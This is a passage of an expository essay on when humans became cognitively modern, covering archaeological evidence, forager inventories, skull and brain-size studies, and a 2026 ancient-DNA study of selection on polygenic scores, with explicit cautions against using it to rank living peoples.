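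In practice, archaeologists define behavioural modernity by a list of such signs, and their lists differ. April Nowell's includes compound tools, burials, pigments, ornaments, engravings, figurines and musical instruments. Richard Klein, at Stanford, accepts only unmistakable art and beads that somebody carefully cut and ground, which rules out most of the older candidates. A stricter list gives a later date, so some of the disagreement about when people became modern is about which signs to count.

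The term also has odd results. People reached Australia by sea at least 50,000 years ago, which suggests planning, but left relatively few lasting ornaments or artworks for a long time afterwards. Sterelny once wrote that they "ceased to be modern after they arrived". He meant that their society had become less able to store and improve its knowledge. He was making no claim about their brains, but a reader from another field could easily think he was.

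### The main finds

The dates below are those in Stibbard-Hawkes's article and the commentaries that accompany it.

| Years ago | Find | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 540,000 to 440,000 | Shell with carved lines, from the time of *Homo erectus* | Java |
| At least 476,000 | Worked timber with a joint | Kalambo Falls, Zambia |
| At least 280,000, perhaps 500,000 | Hafted stone tools | Africa |
| 295,000 and 260,000 | Ochre use | Kenya and Zambia |
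| At least 142,000 | Shell beads with holes | North Africa |
| 75,000 | Ochre with engraved patterns | Blombos Cave, South Africa |
| 45,500 and 43,900 | Paintings of wild pigs and of a hunt | Sulawesi, Indonesia |
| 35,000 | Ivory figure of a woman | Hohle Fels, Germany |

The timber at Kalambo Falls is far older than any known fossil of *Homo sapiens*. Someone cut a notch in one log to sit it across another, perhaps as part of a platform or walkway. Larry Barham, who led the excavation, told an interviewer he would never have thought anyone before *Homo sapiens* could plan such a thing. The wood survived because the ground stayed waterlogged. At a dry site it would have rotted, and archaeologists would have had no reason to suspect that people were joining timber so early.

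Dates for the oldest examples keep changing. In 2024 researchers dated another painted scene on Sulawesi to at least 51,200 years ago, several thousand years before the paintings in the table. Later discoveries could therefore disprove any claim that a practice began at the date of its oldest known example.

### Was there a revolution?

Klein has long argued that a genetic change altered the brain about 50,000 years ago and made full language possible. People in Africa had skeletons much like ours well before then, but in his view they behaved much like Neanderthals until art and eggshell beads appeared and modern people spread across Eurasia. A single genetic change could explain why both developments were so sudden. Brains had already reached modern size, so Klein supposes that the change was in their organisation, which makes his theory hard to test with fossils.

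Renfrew points out that all living peoples share full language. This is a problem for Klein, because people had settled Australia by 50,000 to 55,000 years ago. If the crucial change happened in Africa 50,000 years ago, the settlers' ancestors had already left, and the gene would have had to reach Australia later, despite its having little outside contact. Klein could date the change to before the dispersal, but then it would no longer coincide so closely with the art.

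Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued against the idea of a revolution in *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2000). They thought archaeologists had mistaken the arrival of modern people in Europe for the origin of modern behaviour. In Africa they found evidence of blades, bone tools, pigment, fishing and long-distance exchange tens of thousands of years earlier, scattered among different sites and periods. They concluded that Africans had assembled modern behaviours gradually and then carried them elsewhere. Their evidence is strong against a sudden beginning 50,000 years ago but weaker for a gradual build-up, because the scattered early finds might be stages in one long development or separate episodes that did not lead to later ones.

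Eleanor Scerri and Manuel Will reviewed the African evidence region by region in *The Revolution That Still Isn't* (2023). They found no date at which the full set of modern behaviours appears, and no steady accumulation across the continent. An innovation may appear in one region, last for thousands of years and vanish, while people elsewhere do without it. Scerri and Will therefore reject the idea of a threshold and explain the pattern largely by population size and contact between populations. The pattern fits Sterelny's point that these innovations are practices rather than inborn capacities, and so counts against Klein's view.

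In *Rapid Increase in Production of Symbolic Artifacts* (2023), Robert Kelly, Madeline Mackie and Andrew Kandel argued that the production of symbolic objects rose sharply from about 45,000 years ago, and that taphonomic bias (the distortion that arises because some things survive in the ground better than others) cannot explain the rise. Unlike Klein, they suggest that the capacity for culture appeared much earlier, between 195,000 and 130,000 years ago. On their dates, people were able to make symbols for at least 85,000 years before the rise, but seldom made ones that archaeologists have found.

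Their estimate depends on an assumption they call provisional, that people who can express themselves in ways that leave no trace will also do so in ways that last. The archaeologist Steven Mithen had likewise thought it "intuitively unlikely" that people would make symbols only from materials that rot.

### The belongings of three forager peoples

Stibbard-Hawkes, an anthropologist at Durham University who works with the Hadza of Tanzania, tested this intuition on living peoples, using near-complete lists of the belongings of the Hadza, the Mbuti of the Congo rainforest and the G//ana of Botswana (the slashes stand for a click). Ethnographers had compiled most of the lists in the twentieth century, when all three peoples still lived mainly by foraging. Nobody seriously doubts that these peoples have modern minds. They have full languages, myths and music, and Mbuti men play melodies together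 on sets of 12 to 15 pipes, one pipe per man.

The lists contained 256 kinds of object, with 362 parts in 48 materials. Stibbard-Hawkes sorted the materials by whether they would normally last in the ground. Stone, bone, metal, shell and eggshell would, but wood, bark, fibre, fur and wax would not. He counted an object as lasting if any part of it would last, and as symbolic if it had decoration, served as an ornament, toy, dye or musical instrument, or had no practical use. In doubtful cases he coded against his own thesis. For example, he treated all horn as lasting, although the outer sheath decays.

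About a third of the objects had a part that would last, but mainly because they contained traded metal, glass or plastic. Stone Age people had none of these, so the figures for objects without traded materials are more relevant.

| | Hadza | Mbuti | G//ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of object on the list | 90 | 97 | 69 |
| Chance that an object without traded parts leaves a trace | 17% | 8% | 24% |
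| The same chance for symbolic objects only | 13% | 6% | 34% |
| Lasting symbolic objects without traded parts | Bone beads, eggshell beads | A ceremonial horn | Eggshell headband, waistband, necklace and rattle |

The percentages come from a statistical model and are rough, especially for symbolic objects. The 90 per cent range for the G//ana figure is 11 to 56 per cent.

Only seven kinds of symbolic object are left, and an archaeologist would probably not recognise the broken eggshell from the rattle as anyone's work. Five of the other six contain beads. The sixth is the Mbuti horn, but a settlement typically has only one, and it is more often wooden than ivory. The Mbuti's decorated bark cloth and the unfired clay dolls that Hadza children make would disappear. Graves would add little, because both peoples bury few goods with the dead and may simply leave a body in a hut and pull the hut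 down over it.

Removing traded materials might hide objects that people once made from stone or bone, so Stibbard-Hawkes checked each case. Iron had replaced stone mainly in tools for hunting and preparing food. The alternatives to glass beads and metal bells were mostly things like seeds, twigs and wood.

He concluded that the Mbuti would fail some tests for a modern mind, and that the Hadza and G//ana would fail them too if their beads did not count. The result for the Mbuti is convincing. He discounts the beads because people can just as well make them from perishable things, as the Hadza have done with twigs, tubers and acacia pods. But both peoples also made durable beads, and excavating enough of their camps would probably uncover some. The lists also don't record how many of each kind of object people made, and a single broken necklace can scatter dozens of beads.

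Among the survey's objects without traded parts, clothing had a 1 or 2 per cent chance of leaving a trace, while tools for making other things had a 17 to 41 per cent chance. Archaeologists would therefore probably find older examples of the tools even if people had begun making both at the same time.

Stibbard-Hawkes thinks many accounts of ancient minds commit a fallacy called denying the antecedent. Rain makes a street wet, but a street that has had no rain isn't necessarily dry, because someone may have washed it. Likewise, even if everyone who carves figurines has a modern mind, people who carve none may have one too. He recommends that researchers stop assuming by default that ancient people were primitive and requiring an object to prove otherwise. They could start with no view either way, or assume that all members of the genus *Homo* had comparable capacities until there is evidence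 against it.

He concedes that his lists cover at most 80 years, while an archaeological site may cover thousands. Reinventing lasting symbols from time to time might still be typical of modern minds, even if many groups go without them for generations.

### When absence is evidence

The journal published 21 commentaries with the article. The linguist Aritz Irurtzun agreed that nobody can deduce a missing ability from missing objects, but argued that the objects' absence can still make the ability less likely. If having an ability makes people more likely to leave a certain kind of object, then not finding that object must make the ability at least slightly less likely. Cheng Liu and Dietrich Stout, who study stone toolmaking, defended Kelly and colleagues in the same way, treating the provisional assumption as a judgement about probabilities. They accused Stibbard-Hawkes of attacking straw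 men.

They are right about the logic, but how strongly missing symbols count as evidence of inability depends on why capable people might leave none. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an ancient people are equally likely to have been able or unable to make symbols. If able, they would leave a findable symbol at one site in ten, and if unable, at none. One site without symbols lowers the probability that they were able from 50 to 47 per cent. Thirty such sites lower it to about 4 per cent, provided the sites are independent. But suppose half of all capable peoples make symbols only from materials that decay, such as wood, seeds and bark. No symbols would survive at any of their sites, so thirty empty sites would lower the probability only to 34 per cent, and a thousand only to 33 per cent. The Mbuti are one such people, but a survey of three groups cannot show how common such peoples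 were in the Stone Age.

Irurtzun also objected to treating ancient people as modern by default, because no object could ever prove that its maker lacked an ability. This is hard to reconcile with his own argument, because if repeated absence of evidence for an ability makes it less likely, that holds for any starting probability short of certainty. Matteo Bedetti and Colin Allen made the better objection that brains grew and behaviour became more varied over the long history of the genus, which is evidence against assuming that its earliest members had minds like ours. They would rather weigh the evidence for each species than choose a default for all of them.

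The default assumption of sameness is easier to defend for *Homo sapiens* alone, and Irurtzun expects members of one species to share their basic capacities. But our species has existed for 300,000 years and could have changed in that time. Whether it did is the question at issue, so assuming that it did not is no evidence for sameness.

The psychologist John Protzko doubted that living foragers reveal much about early *Homo sapiens*. Early people spread across the planet and some of their descendants built cities, whereas in his view today's foragers are the few who stayed put and chose to keep the old ways. Even if he is right, researchers can't infer missing ability from missing art, because one people with modern minds and few lasting symbols is a sufficient counterexample. His objection matters more for estimates of how often capable Stone Age people would have left no lasting symbols.

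Yotam Ben-Oren and colleagues thought Stibbard-Hawkes could have gone further, since people able to make symbols might never make any. Someone has to invent a practice and others have to adopt it before there is anything to preserve. One of their examples is building, where they cite a Neanderthal structure in a French cave from about 176,000 years ago, after the timber at Kalambo Falls, and then a long gap until after 50,000 years ago. They also suggest that children may need early contact with symbols to think symbolically, much as they need to hear language to speak. If so, a population could have had the capacity for thousands of years without using it, and one of its babies, raised in a present-day city, might have learned to use symbols normally.

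In *What would be pre-modern human cognition?*, Blurton Jones (2025) asked what a not-quite-modern mind would be like. Anyone who claims to recognise a modern mind should have some idea, but comparisons with apes help little because the disputed abilities are already far beyond any living ape. He also suggested that the spread of people about 50,000 years ago could be explained without a change in the brain, as new techniques may have let women make better use of plant foods such as acorns at higher latitudes.

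Researchers can also learn from the objects without dating when a capacity arose. Liu and Stout point to work by Kristian Tylén and colleagues, who showed people engravings from Blombos and another South African site, Diepkloof. Tylén's team found that the designs had become easier to notice, remember and copy over about 30,000 years. This finding is consistent with people using the designs as signs, but it does not show what the signs meant or whether earlier engravers could have made the later designs.

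Stibbard-Hawkes (2025) replied to his critics in *Hominin cognition*, addressing reasoning from absence, the modern default, the use of living foragers, and whether the faulty inferences matter as much as he had claimed. He still held that researchers would gain by changing their starting assumption. But he also wrote of reconsidering the "probabilistic" links between objects and minds, which is close to what Irurtzun, Liu and Stout wanted. The remaining disagreement is largely about how likely capable people are to leave a trace, and three lists of belongings provide little evidence for estimating that.

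### The sapient paradox

If people had modern minds so early, it seems odd that they took so long to build towns. Renfrew called this the sapient paradox. He dated the modern mind to 60,000 years ago, and more than four-fifths of the time since then had passed before the first villages appeared, and more than nine-tenths before the first writing.

Renfrew answered that settled life gave people new things to think with. People who stay in one place can store food, put up large buildings and own heavy goods. His favourite example was the stone cubes used as standard weights in the cities of the Indus Valley. He argued that nobody could have formed the idea of a unit of weight without first handling and comparing heavy things. Once people had these units, they could measure and trade goods in new ways.

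This explains why one change led to others after people settled, but not why they settled when they did. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (2001) that during the last ice age the climate was too unstable for farming, and there was too little carbon dioxide in the air for crops to grow well. A change of climate could explain why peoples with no contact took up farming within several thousand years of one another more easily than a new mutation could, since the mutation would have had to arise separately in each of them.

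The paradox is also less puzzling if we should not expect people to use a capacity as soon as they have it. Nobody had calculus until the seventeenth century, for example, and historians do not attribute its invention to a genetic change.

None of this rules out a slower change in average ability. The joint at Kalambo Falls shows that someone could cut it, but not how many others could have done so or how long they would have taken to learn. If people 40,000 years ago had learned slightly more slowly or slightly faster than people today, the paintings on Sulawesi might look the same, because a few good painters would have been enough. Objects are somewhat better evidence of generality than of average ability. By 40,000 years ago, people had crossed the sea to Australia, painted animals on cave walls and made beads from ostrich eggshell, which is a wide range of skills for one species. But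 they developed those skills over many generations, so the objects cannot show how many of them any one person could have learned.

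## What skulls and ancient DNA show

The main weakness of objects as evidence is that capable people may leave none that last. Skulls and DNA avoid this weakness because they come from the bodies of Stone Age people, but they are less directly connected with mental ability than objects are.

### When the braincase became round

People today have unusually round braincases. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours, but their skulls were longer and lower. In *The evolution of modern human brain shape* (2018), Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz tried to date when the rounder shape evolved. They scanned 20 fossil skulls of *Homo sapiens*, made a digital cast of the space inside each, and compared the casts with those of present-day people and older species.

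The oldest skulls, from about 300,000 years ago, already held brains as large as today's, but they were long and low. Skulls from a little over 100,000 years ago were rounder, and those from the past 35,000 years had shapes within today's range. The team concluded that the modern shape emerged gradually, some time between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Much of the rounding was in the parietal lobes, towards the top and back of the head, which help with attention and handling tools, and in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. Babies' braincases become round near the time of birth and in the following months, when the brain is growing fastest, so the team suggested that genetic changes had altered early brain development.

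On this account, infants' brains took on their modern shape between 300,000 and 35,000 years ago. Christoph Zollikofer and colleagues argued in 2022 that the change was mostly in the face. A child's brain has almost finished growing when the first permanent molars come through, at about six, but the face and the base of the skull keep growing until adulthood. A change in brain shape should therefore be visible in children's braincases. Zollikofer's team digitally restored children's skulls from Ethiopia and Israel, the oldest about 160,000 years old, and found that the braincases had much the same shape as those of modern children. Only the adults differed, perhaps because their larger faces had affected how the skull grew around the brain. The test is a good one, but only a handful of children's skulls were available.

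Even if the brain itself changed shape, nobody knows what a rounder brain does better. Gunz and colleagues reported in 2019 that some living Europeans carry stretches of Neanderthal DNA associated with very slightly longer braincases. The effect is too small to notice in person, and the researchers did not measure mental ability.

### Whether brains have shrunk

Several surveys have suggested that human brains became smaller after the last ice age. Maciej Henneberg reported in 1988 that men's skulls had lost about a tenth of their capacity. In 2021, Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues analysed measurements of nearly a thousand skulls from the past few million years, using a statistical method for finding when a trend changes direction or speed. They found that brains began to shrink only about 3,000 years ago.

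DeSilva's team drew on ants for their explanation. In some species with large colonies and divided labour, workers may manage with smaller brains because the colony makes many of the decisions collectively. The team proposed that people, too, could save the energy a large brain uses once they relied on groups and on knowledge stored in writing.

Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski (2022) reanalysed the same measurements and found no shrinkage. They pointed out that more than half the skulls came from the past century and only 23 from the period that mattered most. Those 23 came from places as far apart as England, China, Mali and Algeria, where large societies had arisen at different times. Villmoare and Grabowski concluded that brain size had not changed in 30,000 years, and probably not since our species appeared. DeSilva's team replied in 2023 with *Human brains have shrunk*, which treated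 the timing and the cause as the open questions.

The date of 3,000 years ago looks weak because so few skulls support it, but a slower decline in brain size since the ice age is still possible. People in many regions became shorter and more lightly built over that period, and smaller bodies usually have smaller brains, so some decline may have had nothing to do with thinking.

### What brain size can tell us

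Among living people, those with larger brains do slightly better on intelligence tests. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues combined 88 studies in 2015 and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain size and test scores, which means that brain size accounts for about 6 per cent of the differences in scores. James Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.18 among siblings, so different family backgrounds cannot explain all of the link.

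If the figure of 0.24 also held in the past, and brains shrank by a tenth, or about 135 millilitres, the expected loss would be about 4 IQ points. Taking the standard deviation of brain size as 120 millilitres, the shrinkage would be about 1.1 standard deviations, which is then multiplied by 0.24 and by the 15 points in a standard deviation of IQ.

The same calculation gives a wrong answer for living people. Men's brains are about a tenth larger than women's on average, so men should score some 4 points higher. The two sexes have nearly the same average score, though partly because test designers have balanced the questions. A relation between brain size and scores within one group is therefore a poor guide to differences between groups, whose brains may differ in other ways as well. Skulls from the past 35,000 years give no reason to think that earlier people were less capable than we are,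 but they could not reveal a change of a few points in either direction.

### What living peoples have in common

Renfrew inferred that full language predates the main dispersal from Africa because all the descendants of those who left have it. The same reasoning can go further back, because the deepest divisions among living people are within Africa. The ancestors of the Khoe-San peoples of southern Africa began to separate from everyone else's perhaps 200,000 to 300,000 years ago. Like children elsewhere, Khoe-San children can learn any language, and can learn to read and do algebra. If both branches inherited these capacities from their common ancestors, people had them before the branches separated.

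The argument assumes that the two branches did not acquire the capacities separately, and that neither acquired them from the other later. Both happen with simpler traits. The ability to digest milk in adulthood evolved separately in Europe, Arabia and East Africa. It also spread across an old division between populations. The Nama, who herd livestock in southern Africa, carry an East African variant that reached the region only in the past few thousand years. The ancestors of the Khoe-San and of other Africans never entirely stopped having children together, so a useful variant could have passed between them long after they began to separate.

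Milk digestion depends on a change at one point in the DNA, while learning ability depends on thousands of variants with small effects. Separate populations are unlikely to have evolved the same complicated capacity independently. Occasional mixing is also unlikely to have carried thousands of variants across without erasing most of the signs of an old separation. The assumption is therefore reasonable for language or general learning, unless these capacities depended on a single late mutation, as in Klein's theory.

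Geneticists once thought that FOXP2, a gene people need for normal speech, might carry such a mutation. But Neanderthals had the same form of the protein it encodes. In 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues looked at DNA from a wider range of living people than earlier researchers had used, and found no sign that selection had recently spread a new version of the gene through our species.

Shared ancestry is therefore good evidence that capacities are old, even ones nobody used at the time, such as the capacity to learn to read. But this argument, like Renfrew's version, cannot show whether average ability has changed. Researchers can look for such changes only by comparing DNA from different dates.

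### Following gene variants through time

By 2007 there was already evidence that human evolution had not stopped. In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, Hawks recalls that several teams had searched the DNA of living people for variants that seemed to have spread unusually fast, and that his own team found hundreds of apparent cases from the past 40,000 years. But these methods mostly detected new mutations under strong selection. Ancient DNA lets researchers follow older variants too, although the first samples were small. A survey of ancient DNA from Europe and its neighbours found 12 selected variants in 2015, and by 2024 no single study of this kind had found more than 21.

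In April 2026 David Reich's laboratory at Harvard raised that figure to 479 in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues). The researchers analysed DNA from 6,438 living people and from 15,836 ancient people, 10,016 of them with new data, who had lived in Europe and western Asia over the past 18,000 years. They were looking for directional selection, which makes a variant steadily more or less common because its carriers have more or fewer surviving children.

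Migration makes it hard to tell from ancient DNA whether natural selection made a genetic variant more common. Farmers from what is now Turkey spread through Europe from about 8,500 years ago, and herders from the steppe north of the Black Sea followed about 5,000 years ago. Each movement replaced a large part of the local ancestry. If a variant was more common among the newcomers, it would have spread even if it gave no advantage.

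Akbari's team dealt with this by measuring how closely every person in the sample was related to every other. They used this relatedness to predict how common a variant should be in each person's population, and then asked whether knowing the date improved the prediction. For each of 9.7 million variants they fitted an equation:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α + *st* + *g*

Here *p* is the frequency of the variant, and the left-hand side is the logarithm of its odds. The term α sets the level today, *g* is the part that relatedness can explain, *t* is the date in units of two generations (58 years), and *s* is the strength of selection. If *s* is zero, the date explains nothing beyond what relatedness does, and there is no evidence of selection.

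For most of the selected variants *s* was small, with a median size of 0.86 per cent, leaving aside a cluster of immune genes on chromosome 6. Over 10,000 years, or about 172 periods of 58 years, selection of this strength multiplies a variant's odds by 4.4. A variant with a frequency of 10 per cent has odds of 1 to 9. After 10,000 years its odds would be 4.4 to 9, a frequency of about 33 per cent.

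Hawks compares the method to finding asteroids by looking for bright spots that move against background stars, when the stars are jittering too. The results for height show why the background matters. A simple comparison of dates found evidence that variants for height had changed in frequency, with odds against chance far beyond a trillion trillion to one. That evidence disappeared when the researchers took ancestry into account.

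Many of the 479 variants affect the immune system. One that greatly raises the risk of coeliac disease rose from almost zero to a frequency of about 20 per cent in the past 4,000 years. Another, which makes people vulnerable to tuberculosis, rose to about 9 per cent by 3,000 years ago and has since fallen to about 3 per cent. Selection of this kind affected hundreds of variants but accounted for only about 2 per cent of the frequency changes that the team measured. Migration, chance and other processes accounted for the rest.

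These individual variants are poor evidence of a change in the mind. The strongly selected ones were several times as likely as other variants to affect blood and immunity, but no more likely to affect mental and nervous traits. Akbari and colleagues suggest that thousands of variants influence such traits, so each has too little effect for selection to change its frequency much. They had to add up many tiny changes to find out whether they had gone in the same direction.

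### The scores for test results, income and schooling

A polygenic score is a sum over many gene variants, each weighted by its statistical association with a trait in people living today. If people with a certain variant stay in school slightly longer on average, the variant adds a small amount to their score for schooling. The calculation is the same whether the variant affects memory, patience, health or something about the family in which its carriers grow up.

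Calculating a score from ancient DNA requires only the variants and their weights. Akbari's team did this with 563 sets of weights, for traits from waist size to schizophrenia, and tested each set in three ways. They measured the change in the ordinary score, repeated the measurement with every variant counting equally as a plus or a minus, and checked whether variants with larger effects today were also under stronger selection. Forty-four sets passed all three tests, including the three in the table.

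| Score | Change in the ordinary score | Change when variants count equally | Correlation between effect and selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence tests | +0.74 ± 0.12 | +0.70 ± 0.13 | 0.13 ± 0.02 |
| Household income | +1.12 ± 0.12 | +1.20 ± 0.13 | 0.22 ± 0.03 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 ± 0.13 | +0.57 ± 0.13 | 0.15 ± 0.03 |

The changes are measured in standard deviations of the score among living people, per 10,000 years. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors, so the range for the intelligence score is roughly 0.5 to 1.0. Most of the rise happened more than 2,000 years ago, and the trend has been close to flat since then. The rise was spread thinly across the DNA, and the evidence of selection disappeared only after the team removed between 449 and 1,056 regions, depending on the score.

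These figures show the trend that remains after the researchers have removed whatever ancestry can explain. The full difference between the average person of 10,000 years ago and the average person now would also include the effects of migration, which could have raised or lowered the average.

### Checks with East Asian and family data

Geneticists have reason to be wary of scores like these. About a decade ago, several teams reported that selection had made northern Europeans taller than southern Europeans. In 2019, two groups repeated the work with weights from a more uniform British sample, and much of the evidence disappeared. The earlier weights had picked up slight differences in ancestry that correlated with height. Because a score sums hundreds or thousands of variants, tiny errors of this kind can add up to a large one.

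Akbari's team therefore took weights for schooling from studies of East Asians, whose history of migration is separate from that of Europe, so the weights should not contain errors caused by European ancestry. The rise in the score was still significant on all three tests, with p-values well below one in ten thousand. The result is thus unlikely to come only from badly corrected European ancestry.

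The East Asian data help less with another problem, the effect of upbringing. Parents with more schooling may read to their children more, and each parent also passes on half of their genes. A variant that affects only the parents' behaviour will then seem to affect the children's schooling. The same mistake could occur in East Asia, because children there also grow up with their biological parents.

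Studies of siblings and their parents can separate genetic effects from those of class background. Each child receives a random half of each parent's DNA, so siblings can carry different numbers of the variants for schooling while sharing the same class background. When the team used weights from family studies, the score for schooling still rose, with p-values of 0.027, 0.016 and 0.029 on the three tests. All three are below the usual threshold of 0.05 for a single test, but well above the 0.000089 required for the main results, which was stricter because the team had tested so many traits. The family results therefore support the main finding but don't confirm it. The family studies were much smaller, so their results would probably be weak even if the effect is real.

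The researchers also tried to identify what selection had favoured. They divided the score for schooling into a part associated with cognitive test results and a part associated with other qualities, such as persistence. Both had risen by similar amounts, with no detectable difference between them. A score for brain volume had not changed detectably, although it correlates with schooling. Many of the variants that raise the scores for intelligence, income and schooling also lower the risk of traits connected with type 2 diabetes, so selection might have favoured higher intelligence, better physical health or both.

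Akbari and colleagues warn that intelligence scores, income and years in school could not be measured in societies without writing, and so for most of the period. *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*, an announcement from the Broad Institute, where several of the researchers work, states more bluntly that the results do not mean Europeans "evolved to be smarter or healthier". The study does not prove that they did, but it does not rule out a rise in average ability.

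### What other geneticists doubt

Iain Mathieson, who led the 2015 survey, accepts the evidence for individual variants but told The New York Times (2026) that he was "less convinced by the evidence for polygenic selection". According to the news site Infobae, one of his reasons is that the weights come from studies that also reflect environmental differences among people living today. The family data, which were meant to remove this problem, gave the weakest support.

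Shamil Sunyaev, a population geneticist at Harvard Medical School, raised a different difficulty: it is very hard to guess what biology lies behind the statistical signal. This would be true even if every calculation were correct. Arbel Harpak, at the University of Texas at Austin, warned that some changes in ancestry can look like selection, and thought the study should serve as a source of data and hypotheses. Sasha Gusev, also at Harvard Medical School, had doubts about the statistical methods and told The New York Times that the findings "still require a leap of faith".

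Hawks is more enthusiastic about the study, since it supports his 2007 argument that human evolution has accelerated, but he too is cautious about the scores. Most variants in a score are only markers, which work because they usually sit near another variant that has the effect. People inherit DNA in long stretches, but these break up and recombine over the generations, so a marker that works in a modern British sample may have sat near different variants 8,000 years ago. A score can therefore be inaccurate for an ancient population even if it works reasonably well today.

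### How many IQ points it might mean

If a score correlates 0.3 with intelligence test results, which is about as well as good present-day scores do, people one standard deviation higher on the score will average 0.3 standard deviations higher on the test. That is 4.5 IQ points, since a standard deviation of IQ is 15 points. The correlation among siblings is usually lower, and the table uses half the original correlation as an illustration.

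| Rise in the score | Points if the correlation is 0.3 | Points if it is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.74 (the intelligence score) | 3.3 | 1.7 |

For comparison, average test scores in many countries rose by about 3 points per decade for much of the twentieth century, far too fast for natural selection to have been the cause. A change of 2 to 5 points over 10,000 years would not affect whether a Stone Age infant could learn to read or hold an office job, though it would slightly change how many found those things very easy or very hard.

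The true change could be larger, because the score leaves out most of the relevant variants. Suppose that half the variation in test results within a population is genetic, as many twin studies suggest. A score that has a correlation of 0.3 with test results accounts for only 9 per cent of the variation. If selection acted on test ability itself, the missing variants should have changed in frequency too, and in the simplest model the change of 4.5 points becomes 4.5 × 50 ÷ 9, or 25 points. But Akbari's team could not separate cognitive ability from other influences on schooling, and selection may have acted on something else, such as resistance to disease. In that case, there is no reason to expect the missing variants to have changed in the same way.

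It could also be smaller, because part of the score may reflect upbringing or ancestry differences that the analysis didn't correct for, and some of the variants left out may have moved in the opposite direction.

There may not be a single true change to measure. The weights given to the variants come from people in industrial societies, so they are most relevant to the Stone Age infant who grows up in a modern city. Nobody knows how much the same variants would matter in a camp of foragers, or whether they would help or hinder. A variant that makes it easier to sit still in a classroom for twelve years might not help someone track an antelope. The average could therefore have risen if measured by what helps in a city, but stayed level or fallen if measured by what helps in a foraging camp.

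None of these figures can safely be extended to 40,000 years ago. Four times the rise in the intelligence score would be about 3 standard deviations, or 13 points at a correlation of 0.3, but nothing in the study supports a constant rate for so long. Akbari and colleagues argue that selection on individual variants cannot have stayed this strong for tens of thousands of years. If it had, separated populations would now differ at many variants where everyone in one population has a version that nobody in another has, but there are only a handful of these.

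Data from Iceland are another reason for caution. Augustine Kong and colleagues reported in 2017 that a genetic score for schooling had been falling there by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade, because people with higher scores had fewer children. At that rate, it would fall by 10 standard deviations in 10,000 years, about 16 times the rise that Akbari's team found. Selection on these variants evidently changes with the way people live, and we don't know how it affected Ice Age hunters.

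### Why the study does not rank living peoples

The study compares different periods in one region and does not compare Europeans with anyone else, so its results are no evidence that one living people is more intelligent than another. Some writers soon used it that way. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (Anthropology.net, 2026) recounts that one of them concluded, nine days after an early version appeared in 2024, that hunter-gatherers had been much less intelligent than farmers. The study's main figures cannot support that conclusion either, because the method was designed to remove differences in ancestry between such groups.

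Comparing living peoples would require genetic scores that work equally well in all of them, and existing scores do not. Most weights come from people of European descent. The scores predict less accurately in other populations, where the markers are inherited alongside different variants and people live in different conditions. A lower average score in some population might mean only that the weights suit it badly. The reports about height showed that scores can mislead even within Europe.

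There is also no reason to think that selection over this period was peculiar to Europe. The same laboratory has analysed DNA from 1,862 ancient people from China and neighbouring countries, in a study that appeared before peer review. Hawks reports that this smaller sample yielded 40 selected variants, and The New York Times reports that some were the same as in Europe. Africa will be harder to study because DNA decays faster in warm climates. The genetic variation that selection acts on is also widely shared. Anthropology.net cites a 2020 analysis of about 92 million variants, in which 63 per cent of those common in one part of the world were widespread.

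### Crabtree's argument for decline

Gerald Crabtree, a biologist at Stanford, thinks the change has been for the worse. In *Our Fragile Intellect*, a pair of short articles from 2013, he wagered that an average citizen of Athens in 1000 BC would be among the brightest people we know if he or she appeared today. Galton had also rated the ancient Athenians above his own countrymen, but he meant Socrates and his contemporaries, not the people of 1000 BC, when Athens was a small town with no known writing.

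Crabtree estimated that normal intellect depends on 2,000 to 5,000 genes, based on the number already known to cause intellectual disability when they fail. He thought that selection had removed harmful mutations from these genes among foragers, because someone who misjudged how to find food or shelter was likely to die, along with their children. In settled societies, other people can make up for such mistakes. Crabtree calculated that over about 3,000 years, or 120 generations, everyone has probably acquired at least two mutations that harm intellect or emotional stability.

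Two replies appeared in the same journal, one by the geneticist Kevin Mitchell and one, called *Our Robust Intellect*, by Alex Kalinka and colleagues. The British geneticist Steve Jones complained in the press that Crabtree had a hypothesis and no data. The main problem with Crabtree's argument is that harmful mutations accumulate only if selection stops removing them, and it has not stopped. People with severe intellectual disabilities have far fewer children than average even in rich countries. Selection also limits milder mutations. One that reduces the number of surviving children by 5 per cent will last about 20 generations on average, and a population can carry a steady number of such mutations as new ones replace the old.

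Easier living could still raise that number. If the same mutation now reduced the number of children by only 2.5 per cent, it would last about 40 generations, and in time there would be twice as many copies. What Crabtree described could therefore happen, but he had no measurements showing that selection had weakened this much. He also assumed that foraging had tested intelligence more than farming, trade or life in a crowded town, which is as hard to check as Wallace's belief that foraging had hardly tested it at all.

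The polygenic scores that Akbari's team calculated rose over most of the period in which Crabtree thought intellect was declining. This counts against his claim but does not refute it, because polygenic scores use variants common enough for researchers to compare thousands of carriers, while Crabtree was mainly concerned with new mutations, most of them rare. Common variants could have shifted towards higher scores while rare harmful mutations accumulated. Researchers could test this by counting harmful mutations in ancient and modern DNA, but DNA decays after death in ways that look like mutations, so they would need exceptionally well-preserved bones to tell the two apart.

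## Tests given to foragers and to people without schooling

Psychologists can test memory and reasoning only in living people, and today's foragers are not stand-ins for Stone Age people. The peoples psychologists have tested also differ greatly from one another in how they live. The Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon live mainly by hunting and gathering. The Mundurukú, also of the Brazilian Amazon, number about 7,000 and deal with missionaries and government institutions. The villagers in one of the best-known studies grew cotton in Uzbekistan.

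Most of these people had little or no schooling, so the tests show what human minds can do without it. If people who never went to school can do something, it does not depend on school, and Stone Age people may have been able to do it too. A failure is harder to interpret, because the people may lack the capacity, may never have had a reason to develop it, or may have understood the question differently from the person who asked it.

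### Luria's villagers

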